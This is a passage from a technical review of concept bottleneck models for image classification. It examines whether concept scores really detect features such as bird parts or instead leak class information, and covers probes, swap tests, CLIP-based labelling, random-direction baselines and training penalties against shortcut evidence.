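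| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |

Saralajew and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the vectors behind the CEM's displayed scores. Its accuracy at identifying species was 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with instance-level labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy. The probe could therefore detect species information where it existed, and the vectors contained some that the scores did not.

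An ordinary CBM has no bypass, so its 3.6-point gap must have another explanation. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may arise because the model's own label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points with instance-level labels, compared with 1.0 for the CBM, is much stronger evidence.

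Most of the species information remains in the scores after rounding, because a row of zeros and ones can still identify a species. For the CBM trained on instance-level labels, too, a probe on the rounded scores named 52% of species correctly, although the annotations used to train the CBM support only about 37%. Averaging out the annotators' mistakes may explain part of this increase.

### Restricting what each score can see

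To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a network whose parts they could change separately. The network computes a feature vector for every concept at each position in the photograph and compares each vector with the one learned for that concept. A concept's score is the highest similarity found at any position. They trained this network on class-level concept labels without species labels, then fitted a probe to the scores.

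The main experiment varied how much of the photograph could affect the features at each position. In ResNet-50, most or all of the photograph can affect them, while in BagNet only a small square patch can. The widest patch tested, 33 pixels across, covers about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

| Network | Width of patch | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
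| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 0.74 | 16% |

The audit concludes that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. Some use of that wider view is legitimate, since a wing's shape or the pattern on a back may not fit into 33 pixels. The networks with smaller patches also predicted concepts less accurately, as one would expect if they were missing real evidence. The audit acknowledges that replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet may also change more than the patch size. The drop from 72 to 43% is therefore not a pure measure of how much the scores relied on proxies.

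The audit treats the 43% as a sign that BagNet-33's scores carry about as much species information as the annotations do. The 43% and the 37.5% are less comparable than they appear, because this BagNet learned from class-level labels and the 37.5% comes from instance-level labels. When the same network was trained on instance-level labels, the probe reached only 25%.

Joint training put species information back into the concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues added a species loss to BagNet-33, the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the scores rose from 43 to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6%.

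They also studied the size of the numbers inside an ordinary CBM. Before the sigmoid, a concept score is

score = ‖w‖ · ‖g(x)‖ · cos θ

where g(x) here means the feature vector that the network computes from the photograph, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. A longer feature vector can therefore make many scores extreme at once, whichever concepts it points towards. When they fixed the length of both vectors at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4%, but concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8 to 81.6%.

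They infer that the length carries species information. By their own reasoning, though, species accuracy may instead have collapsed because all the concepts in this model share one feature vector, and a vector of fixed length cannot point towards many different concept vectors at once. Either way, the model lost almost all its ability to name species, while its concept accuracy fell by about one point.

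### Reading the tail from the head

BagNet-33 reached 90.4% accuracy against the class-level labels, well above the annotators' 82%, although each of its scores comes from a single small patch. The locations of these patches suggest how it did this, and they are known exactly, so the doubts about saliency maps do not apply.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of this patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept names. They used only photographs in which the part was visible, the annotator was fairly sure of the concept, and the network had correctly predicted it.

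| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image. The network trained on class-level labels therefore found the tail less often than a randomly chosen position might have, even though the tail was visible and the prediction was correct. The network mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head.

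The two networks had the same design and the same 112 concepts, so the difference comes from the labels. A network can often identify the species from a small patch of the head, and the species determines all 112 class-level labels. Instance-level labels differ between photographs of the same species, so they are harder to predict from the head.

Instance-level labels reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Neither network reliably located tails and legs, which are small. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. The patch was closer to the correct part in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with instance-level labels, where chance is 50%.

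### Blurring the evidence

They also blurred the body part that each concept names and measured how much the concept's score changed, using BagNet-33 and a CEM, both trained on class-level labels. The BagNet scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. The same preference for the head appeared in these results. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while scores for the other concepts fell by only 0.135 when their own parts were blurred.

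The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034. Blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect. Yet the CEM changed its species prediction in 19.4% of these tests. Someone comparing the scores before and after could not tell why the model now predicted a different species.

Part of the stability may come from the sigmoid, which compresses large values. If a score's value before the sigmoid falls from 6 to 4, the displayed score falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The CEM may also have correctly inferred the blurred part from the rest of the bird, and some predictions may have changed because of blur in general. These explanations make it less certain that the CEM ignores a visible part, but they don't make its scores more useful for explaining why its predictions changed.

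This agrees with the earlier masking results for CEMs on CUB, but the raw drops for the CEM and BagNet are not comparable. The CEM used a different network and uncropped photographs, and its scores are on a different scale. Saralajew and colleagues limit their conclusions to CUB and these 112 concepts. Their location test covers only correct predictions of concepts that name a body part, so it does not show what causes false positives. They tested whether scores depend on the evidence a person would check before making a correction, but they did not test human corrections.

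### Concept predictors that can replace one another

A few months earlier, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez had concluded that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable. Their main evidence is the swap test. For CUB, they jointly trained five CBMs from different random starting points, with the concept loss at its full weight of 1. The original models identified the species correctly 70.7% of the time, and the 20 pairs that combined one model's concept predictor with another's label predictor averaged 70.2%. One concept predictor was weaker than the rest, and it did about equally badly with every label predictor.

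They also checked that the label predictors relied on which concepts were present, not just how many. When they shuffled the concepts before passing them on, species accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 0.5%. Mean balanced accuracy across the concepts was 0.91, and no concept was below 0.6.

On their artificial images of coloured shapes, they varied the weight on the concept loss. The task had five classes, so guessing gives 20%.

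| Weight on concept loss | Original models | Swapped models | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With little weight on the concept labels, each model developed a private code that meant nothing to the others.

To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one concept predictor with five label predictors at once. Each label predictor receives the scores with a random 20% set to zero, so the five cannot all converge on the same solution. A second stage penalises label predictors for depending on unreliable concepts. For concept k in image i, the weight of the penalty is

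ωᵢₖ = (1 − rₖ) + β · Uᵢₖ

where rₖ is the concept's balanced accuracy on held-out data, Uᵢₖ measures how much independently trained concept predictors disagree about it in that image, and β sets the importance of this disagreement. The penalty multiplies ωᵢₖ by the sensitivity of the label loss to that concept's score.

At a concept weight of 0.1, training with five label predictors raised the accuracy of swapped models from 26% to 49%, and the penalty raised it to 51%. On CUB, swapping lowered accuracy by only 0.84 points with five label predictors and 0.64 with the penalty added. Species accuracy was 71.4% and 69.2% respectively. The method would not help against proxies that every model shares. If all the concept predictors predict "white tail" from the head and match the labels, rₖ is high and Uᵢₖ is low, so the concept counts as reliable.

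### Does interchangeability show detection?

The swap test also can't detect proxies that the models share, and a lookup is the extreme case. If all five CBMs used a lookup, they could pass every one of these tests on CUB without detecting any concepts. Swapping would barely reduce accuracy, shuffling the concepts would still ruin the label predictors, and balanced accuracy would still be high.

High agreement with the concept labels also makes a successful swap likely. Each concept predictor agreed with about 95.7% of the same labels, so any two can disagree with each other on at most about 8.6%. A label predictor that works with one will therefore usually work with the other, whatever evidence the two concept predictors use. The swap test is useful for ruling out private codes, but it adds little to concept accuracy as evidence that the predictors detect the concepts.

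The five training runs could plausibly have settled on the same proxy, because they shared their photographs, labels and network design and differed only in their random starting points. *Exploring new ways* (2023) reviews evidence that networks trained in this way learn very similar features and tend to fail on the same cases. One possible reason, suggested by the generated 3D shapes, is that the more distinctive of two correlated shapes would be the same in every run.

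Two models can also be compatible while using different evidence. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. They trained one network to classify images by background colour and another by digit shape. On images where each digit had its own colour, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. Even clusters of random noise could replace the first network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* also treats this as a basic limitation of stitching.

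Swapping concept predictors is a stricter test because no trained layer can convert one model's outputs for the other, so the result with random noise does not apply here. But CBMs have little need for such a layer, because they are trained on the same concept labels and so learn which number to output for each concept, whatever evidence they use.

The averages also hide disagreements about particular birds. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, the five concept predictors scored "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that predictions were more often wrong when the concept predictors disagreed, which makes disagreement a useful warning. But the predictors can also agree because they share a proxy.

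The two studies are therefore compatible. CBMs trained on CUB with enough weight on the concept labels give each score a shared meaning, but for "white tail" that meaning may be closer to "belongs to a white-tailed species". Repeating the swap on ordinary photographs with more models would not distinguish the two meanings, because on ordinary blue jays a predictor that detects crown color and one that infers it from the species would give the same scores. Distinguishing them requires birds whose features differ from those of their species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

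## Are concepts labelled by vision-language models detected any better?

CUB's annotators gave about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Few other datasets have comparable annotations, and Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, name this labelling effort as a main obstacle to using CBMs in practice. Relying on human labels also keeps vocabularies small, because annotators have to go through all the photographs again to add a concept.

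Many recent CBMs therefore take their concepts from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The most common choice is CLIP, whose image and text encoders turn a picture and a phrase into vectors of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together, so the similarity between a photograph and the phrase "white tail" can serve as a concept score.

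Labelling concepts with a vision-language model may improve detection as well as save money. CLIP scores each photograph separately, so it doesn't have to give every bird of a species the same concepts. It was also trained on features in far more combinations than CUB contains, and varied combinations helped with the playing cards.

### From class names to concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the whole process:

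1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training images.
3. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept.
4. A linear layer on top of a frozen image network learns to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. Concepts whose scores follow CLIP's too loosely on held-out images (a similarity below 0.45) are dropped.
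5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class on average.

The label-free model for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, used 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. "Label-free" means that nobody labels the concepts, but the last step still needs class labels.

A post-hoc CBM also starts from a trained network but usually gets its concepts from a separate annotated dataset. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 images with it and 50 without, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and the concept score measures how far a new image's activations extend along it. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text vector for a phrase describing the concept can replace the labelled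 images.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was 70.1% accurate. The post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% with concepts from a labelled dataset and 60.0% with a larger set of phrases. A hybrid version reached 69.1% by adding a second predictor that bypasses the concepts and uses the network's activations directly.

### Agreement with whom?

Concept accuracy in an ordinary CBM measures agreement with people, whereas the 0.45 threshold in a label-free CBM is applied to agreement with CLIP. If CLIP gives "boat" a high score for every picture of open water, a concept layer that does the same meets that threshold.

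For each of the 4,505 concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues also showed three crowdworkers the ten highest-scoring images and asked them to rate whether the concept's name described the images. The crowdworkers agreed that it did in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for neurons of the original network that had been named afterwards. This is useful evidence that the names are not arbitrary, but it covers only the ten highest-scoring images for each concept. If a score responded to dashboards, crowdworkers would probably still accept the name "a steering wheel", because most pictures of dashboards show one.

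Some generated concepts cannot be detected in images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues, lists examples from published bird vocabularies, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". A photograph contains no direct evidence of how a bird sounds or whether it is nocturnal.

Another design, Discover-then-Name, first finds directions in the network's activations and then uses CLIP to name them. Byrman and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce it in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that many of the active neurons did not seem to match their names.

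### Comparing the models with expert labels

Debole and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets that already had expert concept labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. CUB was used with its usual 112 concepts. Every model used the experts' list of concepts. Besides the source of their labels, the models differed in their image networks and in how they learned the final layer, so the labels may not explain every difference in the results.

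They first compared the automatic labels with the experts'. The table gives average precision and recall.

| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things that match a phrase | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

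The poor results on Shapes3d are surprising, since colours and simple shapes should be easy. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the labellers' training images.

The high figures on CUB also warrant caution. The reference labels are apparently the class-level ones, which often mark features as present that the annotators of the photographs did not confirm. A labeller that matches them this closely may be using knowledge of the species. LLaVA certainly could have done so, because each question began with the class of the image.

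Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the labels and measured leakage. They sorted the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they trained one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores work better than the true values, they must contain something extra. The gap is the difference between the two F1 scores, and the measure averages the positive gaps:

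LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ_ℓ max(F1_scores(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ), 0)

Z is one minus the average of F1_true(ℓ), which makes the maximum LEAK 1. Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 of 0.5 with the first concept and 0.9 with both, while the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, Z is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and LEAK is 0.3 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.5.

Each cell below gives the F1 on the final label, the concept AUC and LEAK, in that order. LaBo passes CLIP's scores directly to the label predictor, and VLG-CBM is trained on Grounding DINO's labels.

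| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CBM trained on LLaVA's answers | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
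| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

Many of the AUCs are far below 0.5, the value that random guessing would give. Ordinary AUCs that low would mean that the scores were systematically reversed, so it is safer to treat these figures only as a rough ranking. Even so, the label-free CBM predicted bird species about as well as the ordinary CBM (0.68 against 0.69), though its concept scores were much worse. On CelebA, all the models with automatic labels did at least as well as the ordinary CBM at the final task, despite having worse concept scores.

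Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, which is right about leakage but too broad. On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA's answers had the second-best concept AUC and almost the maximum leakage, perhaps because LLaVA's answers about neckties and lipstick were influenced by the person's gender. But they also found that models with more accurate concepts were better at keeping information about different concepts in separate scores.

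The low leakage on CUB is not very reassuring, because enough class-level labels identify the species almost perfectly. That leaves little room for any model's scores to predict the species better than the true values do.

### Random concepts can work nearly as well

These models can predict labels well from poor concept scores because the scores don't need to mean anything. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrate this by replacing the concept directions with random ones. (They use "post-hoc" for label-free models as well.)

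Suppose an image network outputs 1,000 activations, but these vary in only 50 independent ways. Fifty random weighted sums of the activations are then almost always enough to work out all 1,000. In matrix form, write the activations as a = Uz, where z contains the 50 underlying values. A random matrix P turns them into "concept scores" c = Pa = PUz. If there are at least as many scores as underlying values, one can solve for z and recover

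a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If the original network computed its class scores as Wa, a label predictor with the weights WU(PU)⁺ computes exactly the same class scores from c. This is still a single linear layer, the kind that people regard as easy to interpret.

Real activations do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, but a related theorem covers curved surfaces. The number of random directions it requires grows linearly with the surface's dimension and only logarithmically with the number of activations.

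As Schmalwasser and colleagues added random directions in experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the original network. CBMs with real concepts did only slightly better than CBMs with the same number of random directions, and results on CUB were similar. Schmalwasser and colleagues credit an earlier version of this finding to *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). The label predictors had a penalty that encourages sparsity, so sparsity alone doesn't prevent random directions from giving high accuracy.

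Accuracy is a better test of the concepts when the bottleneck is small. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) compared selected concepts with concepts sampled at random from the same pool, and the advantage of selection was clearest when there were few concepts. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts, and label-free models often have thousands. A label-free CBM's high accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that its 4,505 concept names are right.

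### Two ways for the concepts to go wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of wrong concepts. First, the images used to learn a concept may look unlike those in the task. For example, "striped" learned from fabrics may not carry over to fish. Second, a vision-language model may make systematic mistakes when it labels the task's own images.

They tested both on Elements, a set of generated images in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to name the combination, such as "red striped square". They measured task accuracy twice, once with a learned label predictor and once with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, which cannot adapt to wrong scores. The first column of results apparently measures agreement with the training labels.

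| Concept labels | Agreement with training labels | Agreement with true concepts | Task accuracy, learned predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True, very different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True, with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| From CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| From DINOv3, used like CLIP | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
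| From Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures were visible with the learned predictor, and agreement with the training labels was no better a guide. The model trained on CLIP's labels agreed with its training labels slightly more often than the model trained on noisy labels agreed with its own, but it was right about the true concepts only 56% of the time, compared with 98% for the noisy-label model.

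Random errors did little harm because, for every kind of image, most of the labels were still correct. Systematic errors give the concept layer something to learn. If the labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water, the best way to match its labels is to detect water. For a linear concept layer trained to its optimum, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the result is also optimal for the true concepts only if

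E[(c̃ₖ(x) − cₖ(x)) · fⱼ(x)] = 0

for every concept k and activation j. Here c̃ₖ is the automatic label, cₖ the true one and fⱼ(x) the activation. In words, the labeller's mistakes must be unrelated to anything the network represents about the image.

This leads to two checks. The first detects unsuitable training images by training a classifier to tell their activations from those of the task images. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The correlation between this distance and the extra concept errors on the new images was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB. The check needs no concept labels for the task images, so it is practical to use routinely.

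Detecting systematic labelling errors requires measuring how often the labeller is wrong and how strongly its mistakes correlate with the activations, which takes true labels for at least a sample of images. The correlation is also a weak basis for choosing a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but its model was almost useless with the correct rule. It rarely detected concepts that were present, but could still match 85% of the true labels because most concepts are absent from any one object.

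Neither check tests whether the layer detects the concept itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true labels as well as possible on images from the task. If spheres and toruses always appear together in those images, a layer that scores "sphere" by detecting toruses is perfectly faithful by this definition.

### CLIP's score for a part that is out of view

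In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP responds to a concept or to its usual surroundings. For a concept associated with a class, such as a part of a bird, they compared three groups of images: members of the class with the part visible, members of the class with the part not visible, and members of another class that lacks the part. They used CUB, ImageNet and MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments with features such as arches and domes.

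| Dataset | Mean score, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On CUB, changing the class moved the score by almost 3 points, while removing the part moved it by 0.03 in the wrong direction. Because CLIP outputs a similarity rather than a yes or no, Kazmierczak and colleagues counted how often a group without the concept scored higher on average than a group with it. This happened in 50% of comparisons on CUB, the rate expected from guessing, and in 40% on the other two datasets.

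The choice of photographs may explain part of the failure. Images in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that this raises their scores. It can also be reasonable to infer a hidden tail from the rest of a bird, but these scores differ little between a visible tail and an inferred one.

Their correction, CHILI, splits CLIP's score into a part that comes from the object and a part that comes from its context. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, and components called attention heads gather information from them. Apart from a small remainder, the score is a sum of contributions from every head and patch, so each head has a map showing where its contribution came from. Using images in which people have outlined the concept, CHILI measures how well each head's map overlaps with the outline. It gives the head a weight of

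w = average of (1 − e^(−α · IoU))

where IoU is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area they cover together, and α is a constant. A head that usually looks at the concept gets a high weight, and one that usually looks elsewhere gets a weight near zero. The corrected score is the weighted sum, after a filter has removed isolated spikes from the maps.

The next table shows how well the scores separated images with the concept from images of the same class without it, and how accuracy changed in a CBM that used the scores.

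| Dataset | AUC, original score | AUC, corrected score | CBM accuracy, original | CBM accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.6% | 72.8% |

The correction helped on all three datasets with little downside, but an AUC of 0.533 is still close to guessing. As with the keypoint scores, a patch's contribution can already contain information from elsewhere in the picture. CHILI also requires people to draw the outlines, which brings back some of the labour that CLIP was supposed to save.

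### Does wider training data weaken proxies?

Training on wider data should weaken proxies that arise by chance in one small dataset. A model trained on images of boats in garages and on trailers should be less likely to treat water as a boat. But many correlations also hold across the internet, and captions do little to help a model separate the correlated features. Someone who captions a photograph "a crow on a fence" rarely adds that its tail is out of view, so CLIP gets little training signal for distinguishing a crow from a crow with a visible tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite several studies in which CLIP relied on spurious features, and the logo that misled the truck classifier is another example.

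The vocabulary can also include context, since Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly ask for things seen around a class in one of their prompts. This is less of a problem, because a reader can see when a model predicts "boat" partly from a concept named "water" and can object. A proxy is harmful when the score named "boat" is really a score for water.

A label-free CBM also loses some of the benefit of CLIP's wide training, because its concept layer learns to imitate CLIP only on the task's own images. Even if CLIP recognised yellow bellies perfectly, a layer trained on birds whose bellies and breasts are nearly always the same colour could reproduce CLIP's scores from the breast alone. LaBo avoids this problem by using CLIP's scores directly, but it depends entirely on what CLIP responds to.

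Better labellers will solve part of the problem. The labellers in these studies are much weaker than the multimodal models of late 2026, which should make fewer mistakes about coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to help but to need more computing power. A perfect labeller would remove the systematic errors that Schmalwasser and colleagues describe, and it would mark a hidden tail as hidden. But it would still give identical labels to concepts that always appear together, as a careful human annotator would.

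## Can concept predictors be trained to use the right evidence?

Concept labels do not specify which evidence a predictor should use. Researchers have tried to supply that information by penalising models for using the wrong part of an image, by designing models that predict each concept from a particular region, and by tying concepts to example images that people can inspect.

These methods often produce better-looking explanations. But a model trained to produce good maps may pass a map-based test without using the evidence the map highlights, so the useful tests measure something the training did not target.

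### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Someone first marks the irrelevant pixels in the training images. The loss is then

L = L_label + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

plus a standard penalty on large weights. A_nd is 1 if pixel d in image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in the pixel. Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant pixel should be.

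They tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% on the test. The same network reached 96% on digits without squares. When they marked the squares in the training images as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to match that of the network trained without squares.

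This is a good test because it changes the squares themselves, while the penalty applies only to gradients, which describe small changes. The training data has ten shades, one for each digit, and a network could keep its output constant around each shade but change it abruptly between them. Its gradients would then be zero on every training image, even though the shade still decided the answer. Such a network would have done badly when the shades were random.

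*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods of this kind and checked each with explanation methods that its training had not targeted. The table shows some of the results for pictures of clothing with the same kind of decoy square. A network trained without squares was 89.1% accurate. The last three columns score how much each type of explanation focuses on the square, so lower is better. LIME hides pieces of an image and records how the prediction changes.

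| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Reward for highlighting the right region | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The penalty on input gradients removed the square from the gradient maps, but Grad-CAM and LIME still highlighted it. Those two methods probably overstate how much the network used the square, since a network that still relied heavily on it could hardly have matched the accuracy of the one trained without squares. The penalty on Grad-CAM maps produced by far the cleanest Grad-CAM maps, but accuracy was 11 points lower. The penalty may have caused some of that drop by impairing learning in general, because this network was also right on only 90%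 of its training images. Still, choosing between the two networks by their Grad-CAM maps would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

Rewarding the model for highlighting the right region did not improve accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues note that a model rewarded for using the right evidence may still use the wrong evidence as well.

On a set of skin-cancer photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the focus on the misleading region, as measured by Grad-CAM, from 35.2% to 0.9% and left accuracy at 88.4%. None of the six methods raised accuracy on these photographs, so the only evidence of improvement comes from the Grad-CAM maps.

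The penalty can work with little annotation. In the experiment with corner pixels described earlier, Ross and colleagues could switch the network to the other rule by marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them. A concept model would need more annotation because each concept needs its own mask. The tail, for example, is relevant to "white tail" but not to "curved bill". CUB's part positions could provide rough masks, but few other datasets have similar annotations.

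λ₁ is also hard to choose. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading cue, models that use the cue will score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the two terms of the loss are about equal.

The paper also proposes a version that needs no masks. It trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, then trains another with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels. After several rounds, an expert chooses among the networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained on images without the squares, although some later networks began to use the squares again. This procedure could be useful for concept predictors because it pushes networks towards different evidence, while networks that differ only in their random starting points may all learn the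 same proxy.

### Telling a model never to use colour

A mask can only mark a region of an image, so it can't separate the right evidence from the wrong evidence when both are in the same region. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces the CLEVR-Hans dataset to study this problem. The dataset contains generated scenes of simple objects, and the class depends on which objects are present. In the three-class version, images in the first class always contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training and validation image, but its colour is random in the test images. Images in the second class contain a small sphere that is always metal in training and validation but can be another material in the test images. The third class has no misleading cue.

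If a saliency map highlights the cube, the network may be using its shape, its size or its colour. A user cannot forbid the use of colour alone by marking pixels, because the same pixels show the shape.

Stammer and colleagues therefore used a two-stage model, much like a CBM. The first stage lists the objects in the scene with their shape, size, colour, material and position. The second predicts the class from this list. They applied Integrated Gradients to the list instead of the pixels to show which properties the second stage used. A loss penalised the difference between this explanation and the properties that a user says are relevant. They simulated the user by supplying the true class rules. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network with masks showing the relevant objects.

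| Model | Validation, misleading cues present | Test, cues randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network with masks | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-stage model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-stage model with feedback on concepts | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The masks made the image network's maps focus more clearly on the relevant objects but barely changed its accuracy. Feedback on concepts closed about half of the remaining gap for the two-stage model. Because the test randomises colour and material, this gain is a change in the model's behaviour and not just a better explanation. Masks helped more in a larger version with seven classes, raising the image network's test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

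A single general rule, that grey is never relevant, also raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%. Across all three classes, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

These results concern the label predictor. Stammer and colleagues trained the concept predictor on the original CLEVR scenes, which lack these misleading combinations, and assumed its predictions were nearly perfect. When they gave the label predictor the true concepts, test accuracy was close to perfect, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from the concept predictor.

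If a CBM's first stage learned from scenes in which every large cube was grey, its score for "cube" might depend on the colour. A label predictor could then obey the rule "never use grey" and still use the colour through the "cube" score. Feedback on concepts can correct which concepts a model uses, but only if the scores already measure the concepts they are named after.

### Building locality into the model

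Other researchers try to make the concept predictor itself use the right region. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* does this without human labels. It cuts each image into overlapping patches and uses CLIP to score each patch separately against every concept. The bird's head therefore cannot raise a tail patch's score for "white tail" unless the patch also includes the head.

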